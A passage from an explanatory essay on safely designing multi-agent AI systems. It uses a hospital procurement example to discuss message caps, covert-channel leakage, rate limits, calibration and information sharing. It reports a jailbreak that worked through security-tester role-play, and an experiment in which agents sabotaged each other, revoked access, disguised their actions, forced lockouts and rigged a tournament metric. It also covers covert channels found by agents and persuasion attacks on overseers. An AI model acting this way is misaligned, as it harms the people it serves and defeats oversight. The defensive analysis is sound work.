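*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) treats the campaign as a clear example of safety that fails to carry over from individual agents to a group, and adds that even a willingness to accept correction can be lost this way. The example is less clear than that suggests, because the attackers also pretended to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude's cooperation. Nobody knows whether the deception would have worked on an agent that saw the whole plan. The campaign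 was eventually detected because the activity was sustained, which no single task would have revealed.

### Does distribution make AI safer?

Drexler (2019) makes the best-known case for building advanced AI out of many limited parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposes a growing collection of services and argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent with broad goals. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Some services develop new ones, so the collection as a whole can become as capable as anyone needs.

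Drexler sees several safety advantages in this. Developers can decide what information each part receives, and a part cannot pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. They can also set services against each other, for instance by having one propose plans and another criticise them. A collection of rational agents also doesn't automatically behave like one large agent. There is no standard way to add up the members' goals, and competing agents may fail to reach even an outcome they would all prefer, which makes their competition useful to the client.

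The argument about information applies fully to language-model agents. If the finance agent never receives the wards' patient lists, it cannot leak them. But language-model agents have turned out to have skills far from their task. Drexler expected specialised systems to lack such skills, since developers would have no reason to pay for them. The hospital's stock agent may run on the same general-purpose model as the other three, in which case it can both count gloves and write a persuasive letter. Its permissions and data limit what it does much more than its skills do.

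In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from a similar picture but draw a more worrying conclusion. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that a developer will build AGI as one system and test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it might first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents that has general ability even though no single agent in it does.

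In their example, a coordinating agent assembles a financial report from the work of three specialists, which no single agent could have produced alone. The example has the same structure as Spera's counterexample, a rule with several inputs, but the outcome is useful.

Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to create such groups, because specialised agents are often cheaper than the best general model, and standard protocols make it easy for agents to find and hire each other. General ability could build up slowly or arrive suddenly with a better coordinator. The group might also hire people for narrow tasks it cannot do. The change might go unnoticed, since there is no single system to test. The warning signs they suggest are groups that routinely solve a wide range of problems beyond any member's ability, and stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Their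 main proposal is to let agents trade only in controlled markets.

The argument that general ability will appear first in a group of agents has weakened since 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues could point out that most models failed at software tasks that took a person more than about three hours. Single agents now handle much longer tasks. The concern about unnoticed combinations remains, because it applies to agents of any strength. There is also some evidence against the hope that many agents will keep each other honest. Anderson cites an experiment in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

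The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone controls the whole network. The advantages Drexler describes are available to an owner who decides what each part may see and do, whereas Tomašev and colleagues are most concerned about networks that nobody designed. The hospital has this control as long as it runs all four agents, since it can list their abilities and repeat the reachability check whenever one of them gets a new permission. If a supplier's sales agent joins, the hospital can no longer make a complete list and has to treat that agent like any outsider who can send mail.

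### When a group counts as one agent

The reachability check covers what a group could do, but not what it will tend to do. Drexler himself warned that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. To recognise such behaviour, designers need a test for when a group is itself an agent.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose that a group counts as an agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal correctly predicts its behaviour, including how it behaves after someone changes the circumstances. The members need not share a goal or know that they form a group.

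Formally, there are two causal models. The detailed one has variables V, which include every member's decisions, and the simple one has variables V\*, with a single decision-maker in place of the group. A function τ translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, and a function ω translates interventions, such as a change in one member's reward. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

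P(τ(V); y) = P\*(V\*; ω(y))

A simple model of the group is valid if changing the detailed system and then summarising the result gives the same probabilities as making the corresponding change in the model. The group is an agent if the decision-maker in a valid simple model responds rationally to some goal and adapts its behaviour to at least some changes. Without the second condition, a stone would count as an agent that is indifferent to every outcome.

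Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a common machine learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the action for which the critic predicts the highest reward, and the critic's only objective is to predict accurately. Neither part has the objective of maximising the actual reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of the problem, the pair nevertheless behaves as a single agent that maximises it.

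The same could happen at the hospital. Suppose the coordinator chooses the orders that the finance agent predicts will save the most money, and the hospital scores the finance agent only on how accurate its predictions are. Together, the two agents act like a buyer who wants to save money. If paying small suppliers late saves money, the pair may learn to do it, even though neither agent has the goal of saving money.

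No such group agent can exist if every member follows a fixed policy regardless of how the policies and goals around it change, and if the simple model keeps different inputs to the decision distinct. Drexler makes a similar point informally, noting that fixed functions cannot negotiate. Language-model agents may not meet this condition. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, but the model can read about the other agents' aims and adjust its plans, and its developers may later retrain it on the results.

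The rule for combining decisions can matter a great deal. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. The baseline assumed that nothing would change.

| How each country decides | Prediction error compared with the baseline |
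|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (payments reward honest votes) | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

Countries behaved much like single agents under the first two rules but not under the third. This suggests that an AI network's orchestration policy can help turn its members into a group agent, even if the members stay the same. But the simulation was a deliberately simple illustration and involved no language models.

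A designer can use the idea in an informal test by changing one agent's rules and seeing whether the others compensate. Suppose the hospital scores all its agents on invoices cleared per day and then stops the intake agent from splitting invoices. If fewer invoices are cleared, the agents are probably acting separately. If the coordinator starts splitting invoices instead and the number cleared stays the same, it is more accurate to treat the agents as a single agent whose goal is to clear invoices.

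### Conflicting instructions and shared resources

Agents can also work against each other, and their permissions then determine how much damage they do. In another experiment from August 2026, Anthropic had three copies of the same Claude model rewrite a program on a shared server. Each copy had instructions to use a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and gave the agents four hours per episode.

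With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They interfered with each other's programs, revoked each other's access and disguised what they were doing. Some episodes ended when one agent shut the others out by force, and some when all but one gave up.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or without a settlement. Successful agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They left explanations and apologies in shared files, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in.

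Agents could still reach a truce late, or use it to make a decision that belonged to the program's owners. In some episodes with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out and only later reversed this. In several others, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to decide whose version of the program was fastest. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions.

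Better judgement in the models would reduce such conflicts, but Anderson expects that more aggressive training could also make agents overeager, so that even small mistakes in their instructions lead to conflict. Limiting permissions offers protection that doesn't depend on the agents' judgement. In this experiment, agents had enough control over the shared server to remove each other's access, control that none of them needed to rewrite a program. Narrower permissions would have made the lockouts much harder, but Anthropic did not test them, so it is unclear how much of the conflict they would have prevented.

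Designers should give every shared resource one owner. Only the owner can change the resource. Other agents send requests to the owner, and a person settles disputes. No working agent should be able to change another agent's permissions.

The hospital's product list needs such a rule. Suppose the stock agent is told to list gloves in boxes, the intake agent is told to use the supplier's units, and both can edit the list. They will keep reversing each other's edits, and an order placed at the wrong moment will be wrong by a factor of ten. If the stock agent owns the list, the intake agent can only send the stock agent a request, such as "Halden Medical: 1 unit = 1 carton = 10 boxes", which fits into 64 tokens.

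## Setting how much each link may carry

One reason to cap messages at 64 tokens is to limit how much an agent can leak. How well this works depends on how many bits a message can carry, how many messages the agent may send and how large the secret is.

### Capacity and leakage

A token is one choice from a model's vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V entries, a token carries at most log₂V bits, which Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, puts at about 15 to 17. With 65,536 entries it is exactly 16, so the most a 64-token message can carry is

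64 × 16 = 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes.

Yu and colleagues formally define bandwidth the same way, as the largest entropy a message can have. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver is about which message will arrive. Ordinary English carries much less than the maximum because most sequences of tokens are nonsense. But agents that share a code can use those sequences too, so a designer worried about leaks should count the full 1,024 bits.

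The table shows how long different secrets would take to leak over one link at one message a minute. A British bank account counts as 47 bits, as before.

| Secret | Size in bits | Messages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 1 | At once |
| 300 bank accounts | 14,100 | 14 | 14 minutes |
| 50 megabytes of purchase records | 400 million | 390,625 | 9 months |
| A one-gigabyte database | 8 billion | 7.8 million | 15 years |

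The sizes should be those after compression. If the database shrinks to a fifth of its size, 15 years becomes 3.

A cap therefore protects bulk data but not short secrets. Reducing the cap from 64 tokens to 8 would make leaking the database take about 120 years, but the key could still be leaked in two messages, and few useful summaries would fit. It is better to keep the key in the payment software, which can sign approved payments without giving the key to the finance agent or any other agent.

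Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show that even a link with zero capacity can be unsafe. In their example, the first bit takes one tick of a clock to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), tends to zero as n grows. Yet a 4-bit message arrives without error after 15 ticks. They recommend that designers also decide how many bits of a short secret may leak, how quickly and how accurately.

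A leak also has to reach someone outside. Suppose the hospital's intake agent can reply to suppliers. Anything that leaks from the finance agent by email must cross the link to the coordinator and then the link from the coordinator to the intake agent, and the narrower link limits how fast information can leak. The coordinator rarely has much to tell the intake agent, so the hospital could cap that link at 16 tokens and leave the other five at 64.

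Token caps only work for text. Liu surveys 18 methods by which agents exchange the numbers inside their models instead of words, which can save time and preserve detail. One hidden state, the list of numbers a model computes for a single token at one stage, typically has at least 4,096 entries. At 32 bits each, 4,096 entries take up 131,072 bits, or 128 times the hospital's largest message. Much of this capacity may carry nothing useful, but people can't check by reading the messages.

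### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have worried about leaks of this kind for over fifty years. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The confinement problem is how to make sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner.

The program might write the data into storage that the program's owner can read, or encode it in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It might also use what Lampson calls a covert channel, which is something not meant to carry information. For example, the program could vary how heavily it uses the computer while another program measures the resulting changes in the computer's speed. With the right encoding, any nonzero effect on speed is enough to send the data.

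Complete confinement requires that the program remember nothing between calls and that the customer determine everything that goes into the bill and the program's effect on the computer. This may mean slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing the covert channels would carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit the capacity of the channels. He estimates that even a standardised bill can leak a few bits or tens of bits.

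The hospital's links resemble the bill, since the agents need them for their work and can misuse them. Agents may also find channels that nobody provided, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Lampson's condition about memory suggests also starting the agent with a fresh record for each order and preventing it from saving notes. This makes it harder for an agent to leak a database over many months, because it has to keep track of what it has already sent.

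### Overseers who see only small inputs

A cap can also protect the agent that receives the messages. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worries about "attacks", messages that make a cooperative overseer stop cooperating. For instance, a clever argument might persuade an overseer to sabotage its own project. Adding more copies of the same overseer doesn't help, because the argument would persuade them all. Christiano therefore proposes that a group of overseers break each question into pieces too small to contain an attack.

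Developers can test every possible input if the inputs are small enough. Christiano feels fairly safe relying on there being no attack among 100 million (10⁸) possible questions, or about 27 bits, and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, or about 100 bits. A program that tries 1,000 messages a second on an AI overseer would get through 10⁸ in 28 hours, but 10³⁰ would take it about 3 × 10¹⁹ years.

The hospital's messages are far above this range. 1,024 bits allow about 10³⁰⁸ different messages, while 27 bits are less than two tokens. However, Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely a well-meaning person is to ask it, so a long but common question can count as simple. The hospital could get much closer to the safe range by having the coordinator accept only messages in a fixed format. The thresholds are guesses, and Christiano expects someone to find a better measure.

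The main drawback is that overseers may miss what matters. Christiano discusses the example of translation, suggested by Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment. If no translator may look at a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of splitting the group may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Splitting can also hide a danger. If one overseer is asked what a user wants and a second is asked which action best achieves it, the second may end up pursuing a mistaken description of the user's wishes, even though the split looks harmless.

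Small inputs therefore suit routine decisions with few possible answers. Whoever approves a large payment at the hospital still needs the original records, because missing something is a greater danger there than being swayed by a persuasive message.

### Why joint action is hard without messages

Restricting communication also makes it harder to work out what the agents should do. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) studies agents that share a goal but make separate observations and cannot discuss them. A plan for such an agent gives an action for every series of observations it might make. If there are two possible observations after each step, an agent that acts T times needs instructions for 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 situations. With two actions to choose from, it has 2^(2^T − 1) possible plans, which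 is about 2 billion for five steps and a number with 308 digits for ten.

A single agent has as many plans, but it always knows what it has seen, so it can work out the best next step. With two agents, the best action for one depends on what the other has seen, which the first doesn't know, so their plans must fit together for every combination of what they might see.

Bernstein and colleagues prove that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No method can solve every case in polynomial time, and the time needed for the worst cases probably grows doubly exponentially, as the number of plans above does. Planning for one agent with incomplete observations is PSPACE-complete, and known methods need only exponential time.

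The proof uses a puzzle in which two agents have to tile a huge square floor so that neighbouring tiles match. Each is told one position, chosen at random, and names a tile for it. They lose if the two tiles break the rules. To guarantee they never lose, they must agree in advance on a valid tiling of the whole floor, which is more than a million tiles if the floor is 1,024 by 1,024. If they could tell each other their positions, which takes 20 bits each, they would only have to find two tiles that fit.

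Pynadath and Tambe's *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* proves that free communication reduces the general problem to PSPACE-complete, the same class as for a single agent. The proof assumes that every message arrives instantly and correctly.

These results are about finding the best possible plan in the worst case. Language-model agents don't search through all plans, and the hospital needs only a good one, so the theorems don't predict how often its agents will fail. They do suggest that an agent with a narrow link should send only the facts that another agent's decision depends on, such as a tile's position.

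Designers can also make the agents depend less on each other. Goldman and Zilberstein report in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that planning goes from NEXP-complete to NP-complete if no agent's actions affect another agent's part of the world or its observations, and the agents together can see everything. NP-complete problems are still hard, but much easier than NEXP-complete ones. The hospital could move in this direction by giving gloves their own monthly budget, so that the finance agent could pay for them without hearing about any other orders.

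### A shared queue without a limit for each agent

A cap on message size does not limit the number of messages. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

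Each agent had a reason to ask more often, since a place in the queue might go to whichever agent asked at the right moment. But all the agents did the same. Anthropic attributes this to a tendency of agents with the same model and similar instructions to make the same choices. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

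A rate limit enforced by the queue's software doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation. At one request a minute, an agent sends 1,800 times fewer requests than at 30 a second. The limit has to apply to each agent separately, because under a shared limit one agent sending too many requests could use up the allowance and block the others' warnings.

Rate limits also matter for leakage. At 30 messages a second, the one-gigabyte database would leave the hospital in three days instead of 15 years, even if every message stayed within the 64-token cap.

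### Late and lost messages

Messages may also arrive late, incomplete or not at all, which leaves the agents with different information. Suppose the stock agent reports a shortage of 40 boxes of gloves, and a delivery arrives an hour later. If the agent's correction gets lost, the coordinator orders more gloves based on the old report.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into messages in teams of agents working on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work. Of 15,882 runs with a fault, 80.2% failed. The scoring was strict, and at least one run with the right final answer failed because the evidence for it was missing, so the figure overstates how often the teams gave wrong answers.

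Some kinds of fault were much harder to notice than others. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 26.3% for messages with altered content and 10.0% for outdated ones. Missed deadlines and lost reports of finished work never caused a silent failure, because the next agent was waiting for something that didn't come.

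If the link's software enforces a cap by cutting off a message after 64 tokens, it creates an incomplete message, which is the hardest kind of fault to notice. The software should instead reject the whole message and tell the sender to shorten it.

A lost message does less harm if the receiver can get the same information again. On one set of administrative tasks, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which a tool's result had gone missing. In 82 of them the agents later received another result, and 74 of these succeeded. The 28 runs without another result all failed. Teams also did better with a second route that sent the worker's findings straight to the agent making the final decision. They succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with about 3% for the two designs without this route. This comparison is biased towards the second route because the faults never affected it. A second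 route also adds capacity, which matters to a designer concerned about leaks.

Repeating messages is often enough to deal with losses. Suppose the hospital's links lose 1% of messages and each order takes six messages. Then 1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9% of orders lose at least one message, or about 23 of the 400 orders each month. If the sender repeats any message that the receiver hasn't acknowledged, and losses are independent, one repeat reduces this to about one order every four months.

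If a message arrives but its acknowledgement is lost, the sender sends it again, and the finance agent might pay twice. Each request therefore needs an order number, and the payment system should refuse a second payment for the same order. An agent can also leak information by choosing when to acknowledge messages. Moskowitz and Kang propose a device called the pump, which stores each message, acknowledges it after a partly random delay and delivers it separately. This makes it much harder to exploit the receiver's timing.

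Even reliable delivery doesn't keep the agents' information consistent. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, point out that an update may arrive after the receiver has reasoned from old information. They propose valuing a message by how much the receiver's next decision would change if it were missing, late or distorted. By this measure, a correction to the glove count is urgent before the order goes out and has nearly no value afterwards.

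Delay can also affect how agents treat each other. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. As delays grew, agents began to exploit slower responses without being told to. The hospital would have more reason to worry about this with a supplier's sales agent than with its own four agents.

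When an expected message doesn't arrive, the waiting agent needs a rule for what to do. Otherwise, it may guess, or two agents may deadlock, each waiting for the other forever. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) have the designer write one chart of who sends what to whom, which software turns into a separate program for each agent. These programs cannot deadlock, whatever the language models write, but the content of a message can still be wrong.

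The rule should depend on the harm a mistake would cause. Doing nothing is usually right for payments, but a hospital that orders nothing may run out of gloves, so a person should step in after a long silence.

| Missing message | What the waiting agent does |
|---|---|
| Intake agent's summary of an offer | The coordinator asks again, since the email is still there |
| Stock agent's count | The coordinator asks again, then alerts staff after 30 minutes; it never reuses an old count |
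| Coordinator's payment request | The finance agent pays nothing |
| Finance agent's confirmation | The coordinator asks about the same order number and does not send a new request |

### Choosing a cap, a rate limit and a default

A designer can set the limits for each link in six steps.

1. List the secrets the sender can read, with their sizes in bits. If one fits into a few messages, keep it away from the sender, because no practical cap will protect it.
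2. Run the receiving agent on past cases with shorter and shorter messages. Set the cap a little above the length at which its decisions start to get worse.
3. Count the messages that the link needs on its busiest day, and set the rate limit somewhat higher. Reserve part of the allowance for warnings and corrections.
4. Multiply the bits per message by the number of messages the sender could send before anyone would notice a leak. If the result is too large, try a lower rate first, since a delay usually does less harm than a missing fact.
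5. Make the link's software refuse messages that are too long, number the rest and give each an expiry time. Write down what the receiver does if nothing arrives.
6. Lose, delay and shorten some messages on purpose, and check that the agents follow the rules.

The hospital handles about 20 orders per working day, and most links need one message per order. A limit of 40 messages a day leaves room for questions, and the hospital could reserve 5 of the 40 for corrections. Leaking a one-gigabyte database at 40 messages a day would take 535 years, but the details of 300 bank accounts would fit into 14 messages, less than a day's allowance. The hospital should therefore have the payment system look up account numbers itself, so that the finance agent only names the supplier, the order and the amount.

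## Choosing what the messages say

A cap limits message length, but two messages of the same length can differ greatly in how much they help. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) proposes three tests. The format must preserve the information the decision needs, the sender must pick the right facts, and the receiver must use them correctly. It helps to know which test a message fails, because better instructions to the sender won't help if the format cannot express the needed information.

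### What a format leaves out

In Chu and Shen's main example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. The two types are equally likely, and the type received is independent of the type ordered. If each agent reports the probability that the connectors match, both truthfully answer 50%, whatever they have seen. They learn nothing from each other, although a one-word message from each, naming the type it knows, would have let both work out whether the connectors match.

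The hospital's mistake with the gloves has the same structure. The stock agent has only its own unit, boxes, and the intake agent has only the supplier's unit, cartons. Neither can tell alone whether the units match, so the coordinator should ask each agent for its unit rather than for an opinion on whether they match.

Chu and Shen measure what probability reports lose. Let Y be the answer, S the information all agents share, U everything the agents know privately, and P their reports, assuming that every report is exactly right. The loss is

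Δ = H(Y|S,P) − H(Y|S,U)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. In the connector example, one bit of uncertainty remains after the reports and none after the facts, so the loss is one bit, which is the whole answer.

They then tested language models on a harder version, in which a product also had to meet requirements for capacity and temperature. Forwarding the facts gave the right answer in all 60 cases, while combining the agents' probabilities gave it in 44 (73%). That is barely better than always answering "no", which would be right about 72% of the time because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible. Two of the three models had reported exactly correct probabilities, so better estimates would not have helped.

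Probabilities work well when each agent has separate evidence about the same outcome. Suppose all the hospital's agents know that 20% of a supplier's deliveries arrive late. The intake agent has read a worrying email and now puts the chance of a late delivery at 50%. The stock agent has noticed that the last delivery was incomplete, and also says 50%. If the two clues are independent once we know whether the delivery will be late, the correct way to combine n reports is

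combined odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O₀ⁿ⁻¹

where O₀ is the odds from the shared information. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% is 0.25 and 50% is 1. The combined odds are (1 × 1)/0.25 = 4, or a probability of 80%. An average would have given 50%.

The division matters because both agents have already included the 20% in their estimates. Chu and Shen tested this with three sensors and an inspection result that all the agents could see. Without the division, the calculation counted the inspection three times. When the inspection was right 75% of the time, this raised the penalty for inaccurate forecasts from 0.398 to 0.638.

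### Proposed actions and probabilities

An agent can send even less than a probability, for example just the action it would choose. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an example in which this loses important information. Alice and Bob have to choose "yes" or "no". There are three hidden values, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that "yes" is right is

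p = 0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

Suppose b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1. With all three values, p = 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so the best choice is "no". The table shows what the agents send under each rule.

| Speaker | If they send probabilities | If they send actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | Yes |
| Bob | 0.55 | Yes |
| Alice | 0.45 | Yes |

Alice starts with 0.70 because she doesn't know b₂, and the terms containing it average to zero. Bob can work out from 0.70 that b₁ is +1, and he adds his own value to get 0.55. Alice can then work out b₂ and reach 0.45. If they send only actions, Alice learns nothing from Bob's "yes", since he would have said the same with b₂ = +1. She repeats her first answer, and so would every later speaker.

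The action messages lead to the worse choice whenever b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1, which happens a quarter of the time. In these cases the chosen action is right 45% of the time and the better one 55%, so overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 percentage points. With other weights, accuracy could fall much more.

Probabilities work here because every new value changes them. If the weight of b₁ were zero, Alice would start with 0.50 whatever she saw, as in the connector example. But there is little need to save space by sending only an action, since a whole-number percentage takes about 7 bits and the hospital's largest message can carry up to 1,024.

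### Calibration

The calculation also requires the probabilities to be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it states a probability of 70%.

In a conversation this isn't quite enough, because an agent's estimate may drift towards what it has just heard. Suppose Bob should say 0.55 but, influenced by Alice's 0.70, says 0.75. Alice knows that an accurate Bob would say either 0.55 or 0.85, so she takes his 0.75 for 0.85. She concludes that b₂ is +1 and ends up 95% confident in "yes" when she should be 45% confident. Shi and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, conversation calibration, which requires each forecast to remain accurate when the cases are also sorted by the previous speaker's forecast.

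Language models often fail to meet even the simpler condition. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five models did worse than this, some despite reasonable accuracy. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105).

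Confidence can be even further off on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 suitable for analysis, it gave an average chance of 61.7% but settled only 9 (10.3%). The model picked the problems itself, which may have favoured those it was most overconfident about. Its confidence was still useful for ranking the problems, since it settled 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The hospital could likewise use an agent's confidence to decide which summaries staff should check first, without treating it as a probability.

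Shi and colleagues tested whether correcting the probabilities helps. Two agents each saw half the cells of a small maze and exchanged messages before every move. Sending stated probabilities worked no better than sending proposed moves for three of four models, and only slightly better for the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each forecast, using the forecast and the message before it. After four rounds, agents with corrected forecasts solved at least twice as many mazes as agents with uncorrected forecasts.

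Part of the gain came from correcting a simple bias. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, but the models favoured the other two directions too often. A crude rule that replaced those forecasts with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5. The results therefore support checking forecasts against outcomes, but they are weaker evidence that agents can make good use of finely graded probabilities.

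The hospital can make a similar correction from its own records. If the intake agent has reported 90% confidence in 200 summaries and 140 were right, the link's software can replace "90%" with "70%". The hospital will need new figures whenever it changes the model.

### Asking first

Even with a good format, the sender must pick the right facts, which is hard if it doesn't know what the receiver needs to know. In the index problem from computer science, one agent has a table of K yes-or-no entries and another needs one of them. If the agent with the table has to write first, it needs on the order of K bits, since the receiver might want any entry. If the other agent can ask first, the question takes log₂K bits, rounded up, and the answer takes one.

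Suppose the stock agent records whether each of 1,024 products is running short. Sending the whole list takes 1,024 bits, the theoretical capacity of a 64-token message. Asking about one product takes 10 bits and the answer takes 1, for a total of 11 bits.

In practice, agents fall far short of the theoretical capacity. When Chu and Shen packed a table of 1,024 entries into a compact code, the complete message took 233 to 251 tokens. The hospital would need about four messages for its list.

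With tables of 16 and 64 entries and a limit of 64 tokens, asking first gave the right answer in 100 of 100 cases, compared with 74 for a fixed rule that sent as many labelled entries as would fit. The right entry was among those sent in only 29 cases, so the other 45 correct answers were guesses. Both methods scored 100 when the agent with the table already knew the question. Asking first also had no advantage with the compact code, which fitted each of these small tables into one message.

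Asking first reduced the average number of tokens delivered from 61 to 28, but it required three model calls instead of one. It also increased the computation used per case by Qwen3.5-27B, the larger of the two main models, from 4,680 tokens to 12,203. Asking first also depends on the question arriving. Another model, Gemma, left the question out in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, compared with 37 under the fixed rule. All 16 answers were right when both the question and the requested entry arrived.

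A missing question can also lead to a confident error. The smaller main model, Qwen3.5-9B, made 18 errors when agents wrote in turn, all in cases where the question never reached the final reader. In 17 of them, the reader still claimed to be certain. The hospital's link software should therefore reject a stock query that doesn't name a product, and the coordinator should treat an answer without a matching question as missing.

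### Facts that agents fail to share

An agent can ask first only if it knows what to ask. The hospital's coordinator sees "40" in both messages, so it has no reason to ask about units. Psychologists study a similar problem in human groups with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone has point to a wrong choice and the facts that show the right one are spread among the members.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on tasks of this kind. In 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed two options in areas such as hiring and property purchases, then voted. Claude Mythos 5 scored about 85% and the other models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The other models did worse than random choice, which would be right half the time, so most of their groups followed the misleading shared facts. Agents sometimes failed to mention their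 private facts, or mentioned them but gave way once the others had agreed.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) investigated the cause with 65 tasks and 15 models. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. The facts they share count against a hill, because a mudslide blocks its walking trails. Each agent also has one fact of its own: the river is just below the bridge on another route, a dam upstream will soon release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel on the last route, and a fire is blocking that truck. Together, the facts show that the hill is the best choice. Across all the tasks, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

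The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues compared ordinary discussion with two other procedures. In one, software attached everything an agent knew to its first message. In the other, there were two rounds in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and voted.

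| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Everyone's facts attached to the first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |

Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective. It raised accuracy on three of the tasks to 46.7%, while a single agent with all the facts reached 73.3%. Making one agent argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups worked on different tasks.

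These tests exaggerate how often groups fail in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which the shared facts mislead. Most of the 65 tasks also come from a program that kept only those on which GPT-4.1 agents usually failed before talking to each other. More capable models did better in Anthropic's test, so the problem may shrink as models improve. In the meantime, it has an easy remedy.

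The hospital can require messages to include certain facts, even though an agent's full records won't fit in 64 tokens and some of the facts in them are confidential. If the message format has separate fields for quantity, unit and boxes per unit, the software can reject an offer with an empty field. Restrictions on an order can also get lost, so they need their own fields. Required fields work only for information that the designers knew would matter.

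For other facts, the hospital can add a second round. The coordinator sends the stock agent the planned order, "40 cartons of 10 boxes", and asks for one reason against it. The stock agent can reply, "400 boxes is ten times the shortage." With 20 orders a day, a second round doubles the traffic on each of the stock agent's two links to 40 messages. This uses each link's full daily allowance, including the 5 messages reserved for corrections, so it makes sense to keep the second round for large or unusual orders unless the hospital raises the limit.

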